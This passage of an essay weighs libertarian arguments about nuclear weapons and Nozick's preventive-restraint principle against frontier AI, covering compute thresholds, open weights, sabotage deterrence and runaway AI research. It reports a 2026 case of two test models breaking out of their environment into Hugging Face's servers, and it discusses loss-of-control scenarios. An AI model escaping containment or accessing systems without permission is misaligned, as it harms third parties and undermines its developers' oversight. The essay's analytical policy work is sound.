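- Can its owner use it against attackers alone? This is Rothbard's test. A rifle passes and a hydrogen bomb in a city fails. The test says nothing about things that are not weapons, such as reactor fuel.
- Does possessing it endanger others, even if the owner means no harm? Block and Block think that a nuclear weapon in a city does, and Fegley and Dominiak deny that possession can ever violate rights. For uranium the answer depends on how much there is, how enriched it is and who is guarding it.
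- Does it have a peaceful use? A nuclear bomb has almost none, apart from destroying an asteroid, so a ban costs its owner little. Enriched uranium runs power stations, and governments license it instead of banning it.

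## Is frontier AI like nuclear material in the ways that matter?

Some of the people who worry most about AI want governments to treat it as they treat nuclear technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI head Sam Altman suggested one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also cites the atomic energy agency as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay that opposes the idea.

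The case for the comparison starts with the scale of the harm. An AI disaster, like a nuclear war, could kill people who had no part in the decisions behind it, and one careless owner might be enough to cause it. The most advanced AI also depends on chips that only a few companies can make, much as a bomb depends on rare materials, so governments could act before anybody got hurt.

For libertarians who accept nuclear controls, extending them to frontier AI requires that AI resemble nuclear material not only in the scale of its danger but also in how selectively it can be used, the threat posed by possessing it, and its peaceful uses.

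### Aiming a general-purpose model

Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons because nobody can confine the explosion to criminals. Most uses of an AI model pass his test because the user picks the target, as a rifleman does. An engineer can ask a model to find the flaws in her own company's software, and a thief can ask the same model to find them so that he can break in.

A model might help people make things that fail the test. A contagious virus infects whoever is nearby, so Rothbard's rule forbids releasing one, whoever or whatever designed it. But the rule doesn't forbid the textbooks and laboratory equipment that also went into making it. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about weapons of mass destruction. AI could make them easier to build, but so could having more people with doctorates in physics, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison somewhat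 understates the risk, since a doctorate takes years and a model can answer anyone within seconds, but it still shows that helping to make a weapon does not make a tool a weapon.

Developers can also change what a model is good at. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced the ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, before releasing it in the autumn of 2026. The nearest nuclear equivalent is fuel with too little uranium-235 to explode. But turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes an enrichment plant, while anyone with a copy of a model and enough computing power can train it further and may be able to restore the lost ability.

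A system that has escaped its developer's control does worse on Rothbard's test than a bomb, because a bomber at least chooses the city. But Rothbard's rule is about using or threatening violence, and a developer who loses control intends neither. To apply the rule, one would have to compare running a system nobody can reliably stop to firing a machine gun into a crowd to catch a thief, where the shooter also hopes to miss the bystanders. That comparison depends on how likely the system is to escape, so applying Rothbard's test still requires an estimate of the risk, as Nozick's approach does.

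### A file and a running system

Block and Block hold that possessing a nuclear weapon in a city is already aggression, while Fegley and Dominiak reply that possession is not an act. For AI, the answer depends on whether anyone is running the model.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, so whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. Bobby's bomb might go off above his fireplace, but weights stored on a disk hurt nobody unless a person copies and runs them. Mere possession of a frontier model is therefore less dangerous to the neighbors than mere possession of a bomb.

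Running a model, by contrast, can cause harm even without a malicious customer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", in which two models it was testing broke out of their testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

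Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson of the breach is not that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Her caution is reasonable if the breach is cited to show that extinction is near, since two models getting into a company's servers is far from killing everyone. But Hugging Face's rights are the same whether the models "went rogue" or pursued a badly designed test too literally. In both cases, OpenAI ran a system that entered Hugging Face's property without consent, which is a boundary crossing in Nozick's sense.

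The incident also weakens one of Fegley and Dominiak's objections to treating dangerous technology as aggression, because training and running a model are acts. Their other objection still holds, because a test that will probably go well is not an attack in progress.

Block's argument from physical reach is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can calculate a bomb's blast radius, so neighbors can tell whether they live within range. A model's reach depends on the computers it can connect to and on its abilities, many of which the developer discovers only by testing it. Distance offers no protection either. The counterpart of the settler's huge estate on Jupiter is a computer with no connection to any other, and a company that keeps its model on one cannot sell much.

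### What a ban would take away

Nuclear material, unlike the bomb, has an important peaceful use. But an AI Frontiers essay notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. According to the essay, even many of the most common military applications of AI will likely be things like decision support, not weapons.

Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, emphasizes what people lose when regulators refuse permission. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) lists lost products, higher prices and slower growth. It also lists lost knowledge, since people learn by trying things and failing. He cites nuclear technology as an example, quoting the claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" there. For him the nuclear precedent is partly a warning that controls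 meant to prevent disasters can also hold back the peaceful industry.

Freiman's approach weighs costs against benefits, so AI's usefulness counts heavily against a ban. It counts for less in a theory of rights, because customers' gains do not entitle a company to endanger strangers. But people who endanger nobody also have rights, and a broad ban would stop many of them.

The law can largely avoid this conflict with uranium because power stations and bombs need different levels of enrichment. But the same AI model may be able to tutor a chemistry student and help a poisoner. Thierer says the science behind good and bad uses of robotics is largely the same.

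Still, under a limit on frontier AI, people could keep using existing models and would lose only what later models would have added. That loss might include cures for diseases, which is why Thierer thinks that policies built around the worst case keep the best case from ever happening. But weighing a limit against the value of AI as a whole overstates the loss, because it counts benefits that people would keep.

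### Counting chips

Inspectors can police nuclear material because it is scarce, because they can weigh it and measure its enrichment, and because it gives off radiation and takes large plants to produce. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The essay finds no such thing in AI. Four candidates resemble nuclear material to different degrees:

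| | Is it scarce? | Can inspectors measure it? | Can they detect it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Often |
| Advanced chips | Yes, for now | Yes, by counting them | Large data centers yes, smuggled chips not easily |
| Training compute | Only as far as chips are | Yes, with the developer's records | No |
| Model weights | No, once someone publishes them | Their size says little about the danger | No |
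| Know-how | No, once it spreads | No | No |

Chips are the part of frontier AI most like nuclear material. AI Frontiers notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines from a single manufacturer, ASML of the Netherlands, and Nvidia dominates chip design. The US government already requires licenses for some uses of these chips.

But the essay also cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and it predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own. Plutonium makers can also learn from one another, but they all need reactors and uranium. Chips also have many more innocent owners, because a chip that trains a frontier model could also forecast the weather. Most people who hold weapons-grade uranium work for governments.

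### A limit that shrinks every year

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It seems to offer a numerical threshold for dangerous activity, which Nozick could not find for risks in general. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who looked only for training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

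The Hugging Face incident showed the same gap. California's law did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state for a stronger law. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blames reliance on the compute threshold alone, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

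A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much of the models' improvement came from larger training runs and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress.

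If uranium behaved this way, the 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb would fall to about 4 kilograms after one year and about 120 grams after three. The sixfold figure is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues had enough data to separate the two causes for only three families of models, and the yearly improvements ranged from 1 to 50 times. At 50 times, the lower threshold would provide about seven months. At 1, meaning no improvement, it would last indefinitely.

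These findings have alarmed people who want treaties that limit AI by monitoring large data centers. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals. If a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, a secret project could train one on fewer chips. Another commenter concluded that an agreed pause in AI development could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

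A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, the first of Anthropic's most capable series, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models that large, a compute limit would still cover them for a while.

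Small secret projects may also gain less from better methods than large companies do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs but do little for small ones, or even hurt them. In a hypothetical example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The sixfold estimate assumes the same gain at every scale because Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. Compute therefore still limits what a developer can do, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

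Some developers would rather limit a measure closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go past an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Libertarians could welcome this as a voluntary promise. It would help inspectors less than a radiation detector does, because they would need the company's cooperation to measure an unreleased model. Kaplan, who wants to work on shared measures, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

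Whichever measure regulators pick, AI has no natural dividing line. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The essay allows that superintelligence might change this. Until it does, any limit on compute or loss will be as arbitrary as the thresholds that troubled Nozick.

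### Copies and ideas

Unlike plutonium, model weights can be given away without reducing the giver's supply. A developer who publishes them keeps its own copy and can never take back the copies other people have downloaded.

Developers publish weights that are close to the frontier. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored as well. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 it still led the open-weight models, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

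Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. Even so, if a government restricted a dangerous ability only in its own country's closed models, foreign developers could make it available to everyone within months. Dangerous abilities would spread more slowly if other open-weight developers removed them from their models, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking.

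Running a published model still takes hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. That is far too much for a home computer, so most people who download the weights would have to rent machines to run them. Chip controls therefore still have some effect after publication, but they would have to cover anyone who rents enough machines to run a model, which takes far fewer machines than training one.

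Know-how is the hardest of the four to control and may matter most. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies evidently regard their methods as valuable and already protect them by contract, which no libertarian needs to oppose. If the state protected them instead, it would have to forbid researchers to publish their ideas.

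The United States keeps nuclear weapon designs secret by law, but it does not rely on secrecy alone. A better bomb design can need much less uranium than a crude one, but no design works below a certain amount. In AI, better methods keep reducing the computing power a developer needs, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum, so leaked know-how weakens hardware controls.

In 2023, Thierer called digital code "quicksilver" and doubted that governments could control computing power as they control uranium. He also wrote that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware, which is true of much research but not of training a frontier model. He may be right about the long run but have underestimated how much hardware limits people today. He also doubts that treaties alone explain nuclear restraint, because nuclear weapons are so expensive to make. If cost was a major reason for that restraint,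 AI controls modeled on those treaties would work less well as training became cheaper.

### Viruses as the better comparison

Dangerous viruses and bacteria resemble AI models more closely than uranium does. A laboratory can grow a small sample into as much as it likes, so an agency cannot set a safe quantity as it can for uranium. The same organism can be used for vaccine research or for an attack. It can also escape by accident. In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building.

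In 2023, Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which set containment rules for laboratories. Under biosafety rules, researchers may work with almost any organism, but containment gets stricter as the organism gets more dangerous. The most dangerous viruses require sealed suits and airlocks. Under the AI equivalent, a company may train and study a model only behind protections that match the model's abilities.

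Such rules appeal to libertarians mainly because they address the danger of escape, whatever the owner intends. They cover the virus laboratories that Block and Block would exempt. That coverage fits the principle behind Mises Wire's answer to Freiman, that nobody may expose neighbors to an accident without their consent.

Controls on biological weapons have a bad record against states that cheat. Thierer says the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, just as a data center that trains a forbidden model looks like any other. If AI is more like biological weapons than nuclear material, we should expect controls on it to be harder to enforce than nuclear controls.

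Frontier AI differs from pathogens in one respect that matters for loss of control. OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment, whereas a virus does not look for ways out of the laboratory. Researchers also usually know which organisms are deadly because people have already died of them. Developers learn what a new model can do only after building it, and they cannot wait for deaths to reveal an ability that could end civilization.

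### Which nuclear arguments carry over

Rothbard's argument that nobody can aim a nuclear weapon also applies to an AI system that has escaped control. It doesn't apply to misuse in general, because a criminal can aim a model. It does apply to engineered diseases, even without the comparison to nuclear weapons.

The argument that possession is aggression does not carry over to either danger, because stored weights do nothing. A revised version, that running a sufficiently dangerous system is aggression, applies to loss of control. This version is stronger than the original because running a system is an act, but weaker because nobody can calculate the danger as precisely as that of a nuclear blast.

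The property-rights argument from accidents also applies to loss of control. A homeowner who wants a bomb needs permission from everyone within range, and for a system that might kill everyone, that means the whole world. If the rule ignored small risks, it would need a cutoff, and whether it counted against frontier AI would again depend on how likely loss of control is.

Freiman's argument from risk applies to both dangers, but with different results. Bobby gives up only a trophy, while a ban on frontier AI would make other people give up a great deal. The argument is therefore more likely to support conditions on AI development than a complete ban, unless the risk is very high.

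Lemennicier's case for letting nuclear weapons spread partly applies to AI attacks by hostile states. A report quoted by the Modern War Institute suggests that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If so, a second country with the same technology could make everyone safer by deterring the first. But deterrence does not prevent loss of control, and every additional developer adds another chance of an accident. It also works poorly against terrorists who are willing to die.

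The Modern War Institute also warns that the nuclear comparison may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would take effect. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research center CISAC, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack and suggests nuclear winter as a closer parallel. Speed matters to anyone who, like Rothbard, requires that a threat be immediate. A slow disaster leaves more time to act after it begins, so force beforehand is harder to justify, but only if people would notice the disaster in time.

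The case for a state monopoly on warheads does not carry over to either danger from AI. It was already weak for warheads, because a government has no rights that individuals lack. It is weaker still for loss of control, because a system that escapes from a government laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

Misuse is the danger most people have in mind when they compare AI with the bomb, but rights-based arguments about nuclear weapons apply least to it. A company that sells access to a model has millions of honest customers, and the harm occurs only if a dishonest one decides to commit a crime. Libertarians arguing about nuclear weapons never had to work out what the seller of such a product owes strangers, because nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public.

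## May the state forbid an act that is harmful only if someone later does wrong?

Nozick needed to answer this question to defend his own case for the state. He had argued that a dominant protection firm may forbid unreliable ways of enforcing rights because they are risky. A critic could reply that, by the same reasoning, the firm may forbid people to join a rival, since the rival might attack once it is strong enough. Nozick wanted to allow the first ban but not the second, and he looked for the difference in the ethics of war.

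### The super-device and the growing neighbor

According to the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack, or if Y has announced that it will attack once its army is ready and expects that to be soon. X may not go to war just because Y is getting stronger and might attack one day. The obvious explanation is that a country that is only getting stronger is less likely to attack.

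Nozick rejects this explanation. Suppose experts from neutral countries put the chance that a growing Y will attack within ten years at 20%. Nozick holds that X may not attack Y. Now suppose Y's laboratories have just produced a "super-device" with a 20% chance of conquering X and an 80% chance of doing nothing. Y plans to use it within a week, and the countdown has begun. The danger is no greater, but Nozick holds that X may attack, or may threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within two days. He also holds that X may act to stop Y from spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 40 chance of inflicting the damage of a war on X.

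Once Y has started the device, X can be conquered without any further decision by Y's leaders, whereas an army harms nobody unless they later decide to send it. Nozick tentatively proposes that nobody may forbid an act that would cause harm only if the person who does it later makes a major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step toward that wrong. One can test an act by asking whether it would still be dangerous if the person were unalterably determined never to do wrong. Tanks owned by such a person would endanger nobody, but the roulette wheel would be just as dangerous.

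Under this principle, X may stop a wheel with a 1 in 40 chance of disaster but must tolerate a buildup that experts think has an even chance of ending in war. By the time Y decides to attack, X may be too weak to resist. Nozick raised this objection himself but replied only that his position is "not absurd" if Y has peaceful reasons for growing stronger and has not committed itself to any wrong. He offered no theory of why the distinction matters.

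The principle does cover the drunk driver, who was a problem for Warren's idea of an aggressive action. A drunk driver can kill someone without deciding to do any further wrong, so the police may stop him before he crashes.

### How early may anyone step in?

Nozick gave looser and stricter versions of the principle. If a man decides to poison a dinner guest, the loosest version allows others to stop him when he buys the poison, because he is acting on a wrong decision he has already made. It does not allow them to stop a customer who buys the same poison for rats, even if having it in the house makes a murder more likely. A stricter version allows them to forbid only the last wrong decision the murder requires, the decision to hand the guest the poisoned glass. The strictest allows them to forbid only passing the last clear point at which he could reverse that decision, so they would have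 to wait until the guest was about to drink. Nozick did not choose among the versions because even the loosest protects rival firms.

Nozick then applied the principle to what he called preventive restraint, meaning any restriction that lowers the risk that people will violate others' rights. His examples include curfews, gun control laws and orders to report to an official once a week. Many libertarians would condemn all of these measures for restricting people who might never hurt anyone. Nozick could not use that argument, because a state that forbids private enforcement of justice also stops some people who would have punished only the guilty. A minarchist who accepts that ban therefore already accepts some preventive restraint.

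Nozick thought that preventive restraint might be legitimate for people who are incapable of deciding against the harm. If the harm depends on a decision that someone has not yet made, the principle rules restraint out. He also required compensation for people whom the restraint disadvantages, and concluded that little, if any, preventive restraint is legitimate.

### A training run that could go wrong

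An AI developer may be more like the country with the device than the country with the growing army. Even if its managers could never be persuaded to harm anyone, a model they trained could escape and cause damage that none of them wanted. The training run is therefore like the roulette wheel if the chance of disaster is high enough, which again raises the problem of the missing risk threshold.

The company can reply that it will decide later whether to deploy the model. But a model that can act on computers during training or testing may do harm before the company makes that decision. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did so during a test.

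The reply is stronger for a system that stays contained until its developer releases it. The harm then requires a further decision, and a company that releases a system it knows to be dangerous clearly does wrong. Under Nozick's epistemic principle, a company that releases a dangerous system by honest mistake also acts wrongly if it has not ascertained that the system is safe. In either case the state could forbid the release without forbidding the training. The rule should apply from the earliest point at which such a system could act outside its developer's control. That point could be a test, the company's own use of the system, or its public release, and the developer may not know in advance which.

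*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems carrying out AI research by themselves and designing their own successors, with very little human oversight. Starting one might cause harm even if no one later does wrong. It resembles starting a countdown, because few human decisions remain between the start and the outcome.

The company might still be able to stop in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. But the recursion would still be a countdown rather than an ordinary buildup, because a manager who lets it run for another day only reaffirms the decision to start it. In a footnote, Nozick treats a process as already under way if it needs no significant new decision, even if somebody has to reaffirm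 an old one.

Much therefore depends on which version of the principle a libertarian accepts. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning a recursion. If starting one is wrong, the state might be allowed under the loosest version to step in when a company builds a data center to run one, just as people may stop the poisoner at the shop. Under the strictest version, the state would have to wait until the company was about to lose its last clear chance to call the recursion off, and with a new kind of system there may be no clear last chance. But a company that intends to go ahead only if it finds a safe method has not decided to do wrong. Building its data center is like buying the rat poison, and the state may not stop it even under the loosest version.

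### When the machine makes the decision

A developer might also argue that the harm does depend on a further decision by the AI system itself. People are allowed to have children even though some children grow up to be murderers, and nobody says that the parents set a murder in motion.

If the system is only a machine, this argument fails, because the system makes no decision in the relevant sense. In his discussion of preventive restraint, Nozick describes people who cannot make any future decision as "mechanisms now set into operation". That is a harsh way to describe a person, but an ordinary way to describe a program that someone has started.

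If the system is more like a person, the developer has a different problem, because it owns the system, keeps it in a closed environment and sells its work. Nozick would not let anyone do this to a person who has done no wrong. Even when he discussed detaining people for being dangerous, he thought the public would have to house them in something like a resort, with hotels and recreation. A developer cannot consistently treat the system as its property until it causes damage and then call it a free agent.

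The comparison with parents also fails because parents influence a child who has aims of his own, while a developer chooses the training that produces whatever aims the system has. A developer who cannot tell which aims will result is more like someone spinning the wheel than like a parent.

### Releasing a model that others could misuse

Misuse is different because the harm depends on a criminal's decision. Nozick's example is somebody who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. The plans would be harmless if all their readers were honest, so the principle as he first states it protects the publisher. It would also protect a developer who released a model that could help somebody design a pathogen.

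Nozick was unsure about this result. He thought the clearest candidates for a ban were acts that could have no purpose except to help criminals, but asked whether one can always imagine an eccentric with an odd but legitimate reason. He left the question open because it did not affect rival protection firms, which have respectable purposes and would do wrong only if they later decided to. A general-purpose model also has respectable uses, so it is not a clear candidate for a ban. A model trained only to break into banks comes closer, although banks could use it to find their own weaknesses.

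The burglar's guilt does not automatically excuse the person who helped him. Nozick rejects the idea that responsibility is like water in a bucket, with less left for others when one person takes some. If two people commit a murder together, each may receive the full sentence. He thinks someone who persuades another to commit a crime may deserve punishment too. But a persuader wants the crime to happen, while a company that sells a model to the public usually hopes it won't. Nozick does not work out what a careless helper owes the victims.

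By ordinary moral standards, it can be wrong to help someone do harm, even when the harm depends on that person's own choice. Most people would blame a man for lending his car to a friend he knows to be drunk, although the friend decides to drive. Similarly, an AI company does wrong if it keeps answering questions from a customer who has told it that he wants to poison a reservoir. But the company can refuse him only if the model runs on computers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who is using them. A rule against knowingly helping criminals would therefore restrain companies that can monitor their customers but hardly affect developers that publish weights.

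Nozick's distinction looks stranger when the number of users is large. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and that each has a 1 in 50 million chance of using it to spread a deadly disease. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them spreads one is about 86%. The state may stop the roulette wheel, which has a 2.5% chance of disaster, but on the principle as stated it may not stop the model's release.

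A minarchist could accept that the state may not forbid the model's release by comparing the model to kitchen knives. A company that sells enough knives can be nearly certain that some customer will commit murder with one, yet few people conclude that the state may ban them. A disease engineered with the model's help might kill millions, while a murderer with a knife kills a few, but Nozick's distinction depends on whether someone else must still decide to do wrong, not on the number of deaths. A libertarian who wants to stop the release because of its scale needs either a theory of responsibility for carelessly helping wrongdoers or the exception for catastrophe that Nozick left open.

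On Nozick's distinction, the state can more easily justify forbidding an act that risks loss of control than one that risks misuse, since loss of control can follow from what the developer has already done, without anyone later doing wrong. This is the reverse of Dean Ball's position, which limits the state's role to misuse. Ball could keep that limit only by relying on a low estimate of the risk of losing control.

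The principle does not protect customers who misuse a model. A person who has decided to make a biological weapon and orders the ingredients is like the poisoner at the shop. Under the loosest version, the police may stop him at that point.

### A rival country's AI program

The case closest to Nozick's own example is a foreign AI program. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful countries to threaten sabotage against any rival that comes close to superintelligence. They propose turning these threats into a stable system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on Cold War mutual assured destruction.

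According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting a rival's model (model poisoning) and destroying data centers or chip supply chains. The idea is that no country would build a superintelligence if it expected others to wreck the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks. But the threats can deter a rival only if it believes someone might carry them out, so their legitimacy still matters.

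The proposal has two justifications, which fall on different sides of Nozick's distinction. One is that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps by developing weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The other is that the country might lose control of its system and endanger the whole world.

Fear of domination is fear of a neighbor that is growing stronger. A superintelligence that stays under its owner's control conquers nobody unless the owner decides to use it for conquest. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. This is plausible, but distrust alone cannot justify an attack. If it could, any country would be entitled to attack a stronger one, and China would have as much right to sabotage American projects as the United States would have to sabotage Chinese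 ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and may amount to an act of war. In their view, critics who call sabotage coercive have mistaken self-defense for aggression. Nozick could agree if a government had announced that it intended to subdue its rivals, or had clearly decided to. Building superintelligence would then be a planned step toward aggression. But a government might build it to cure diseases or to avoid falling behind, and the same data centers would serve any of these purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which are hard to defend on Nozick's principle unless Iran has already decided to attack.

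The roulette wheel analogy fits the danger of losing control much better. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "global Russian roulette". The country running the program may have no hostile intentions, but that does not reduce the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, since they would be in danger too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow force of this kind against a country developing superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" could include narrowly targeted airstrikes after diplomacy had failed, and they would have to stop as soon as the threat was gone. These limits resemble the ultimatum in Nozick's example, where X attacks only if Y refuses to dismantle the device, and under them the strike counts as defense instead of punishment.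 The treaty's rules are meant to apply even to leaders who sincerely believe that superintelligence would be beneficial.

In Nozick's example, X knows what the device is, when Y will use it and how likely it is to work. An intelligence agency would know much less about a foreign data center. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, that under MAIM bad intelligence could lead a country to attack too early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them. For a libertarian, poor intelligence is also a problem of principle, because if a developer may not run a system without ascertaining that it is safe, a government should not bomb a data center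 without ascertaining that it is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They want countries to agree on inspections and to say in advance which activities would provoke sabotage, starting with an intelligence recursion. This would help, but it depends on cooperation between governments that distrust one another. It also might not leave enough time, since another critic, David Abecassis, has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks.

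An attack meant to prevent harm can itself gamble with people's lives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading AI countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons, and finds it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. If one of them did, it would expose its own citizens and billions of bystanders to a nuclear war. A government that forbids others to gamble with people's lives has to count this risk too. A quiet cyberattack is less likely to escalate than a missile strike, so it is easier to justify as a defense.

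Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. If a country does this anyway and refuses to negotiate, they would take it as confirmation of hostile intentions. This conflicts with the ordinary libertarian view that people may lock their doors. A company might guard its data center against thieves, and Nozick's principle allows even an arms buildup if there is a defensive reason for it. However, Hendrycks and Khoja's strategy depends on AI projects staying fairly easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if they became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

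Other critics doubt that the threats would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Rehman and colleagues add that a country would lose its AI program whether it was sabotaged or gave in, so a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats could still slow such a government down and push it toward safer methods.

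Some researchers propose ways to reduce the incentive for preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. None of these proposals requires an attack, so they don't depend on when a country may attack first. They mainly address the fear of domination, though, and a promise not to dominate others gives little protection if the AI system escapes the control of the government that made the promise.

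### Does a halted AI company deserve payment?

A state that may stop a company might still have to pay for doing so. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding an act that only might cause harm must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. His example is a ban on driving by epileptics, any one of whom might drive all his life without hurting anyone. The ban is a serious handicap in a society that depends on cars, so the people it makes safer should help pay for taxis.

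The state seems to face a dilemma. If it has a right to forbid the driving, it owes the driver nothing, and if it has no such right, it should not forbid it. Nozick answers that the state may have a right to forbid the driving only if it pays the driver compensation. He compares this to two forces that pull in different directions and combine into one, since the driver is dangerous but may also be harmless. He admits that he has not worked out all the details, and Warren regards the principle as highly dubious.

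The principle does not entitle everyone who poses a risk to compensation. If someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger may stop him without paying him. Nozick says the same of a factory owner who wants to use an efficient but dangerous process. The neighbors may forbid it and owe him nothing for the lost profits, even if the process would have done no harm.

His first explanation was that nearly everyone drives, whereas few people play Russian roulette or run dangerous factories. He saw that this depends on how the act is described, because playing Russian roulette is also a way of having fun and running a factory is also a way of earning a living. He therefore asked whether the ban leaves a person worse off than people normally are. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other good ones is not disadvantaged in this sense.

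On this test, a halted AI company has a weak claim to compensation. Very few people train frontier models, and a company that had to stop could normally keep selling the models it already had. The claim is weaker still if the company was reckless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's theory allows people to suppress reckless and criminal conduct without payment and reserves compensation for moderately risky conduct. The best case for payment would be a company or researcher with no other way to make a living. Nozick thought such a person should perhaps receive something, but he called the supposition that no other living was available extravagant.

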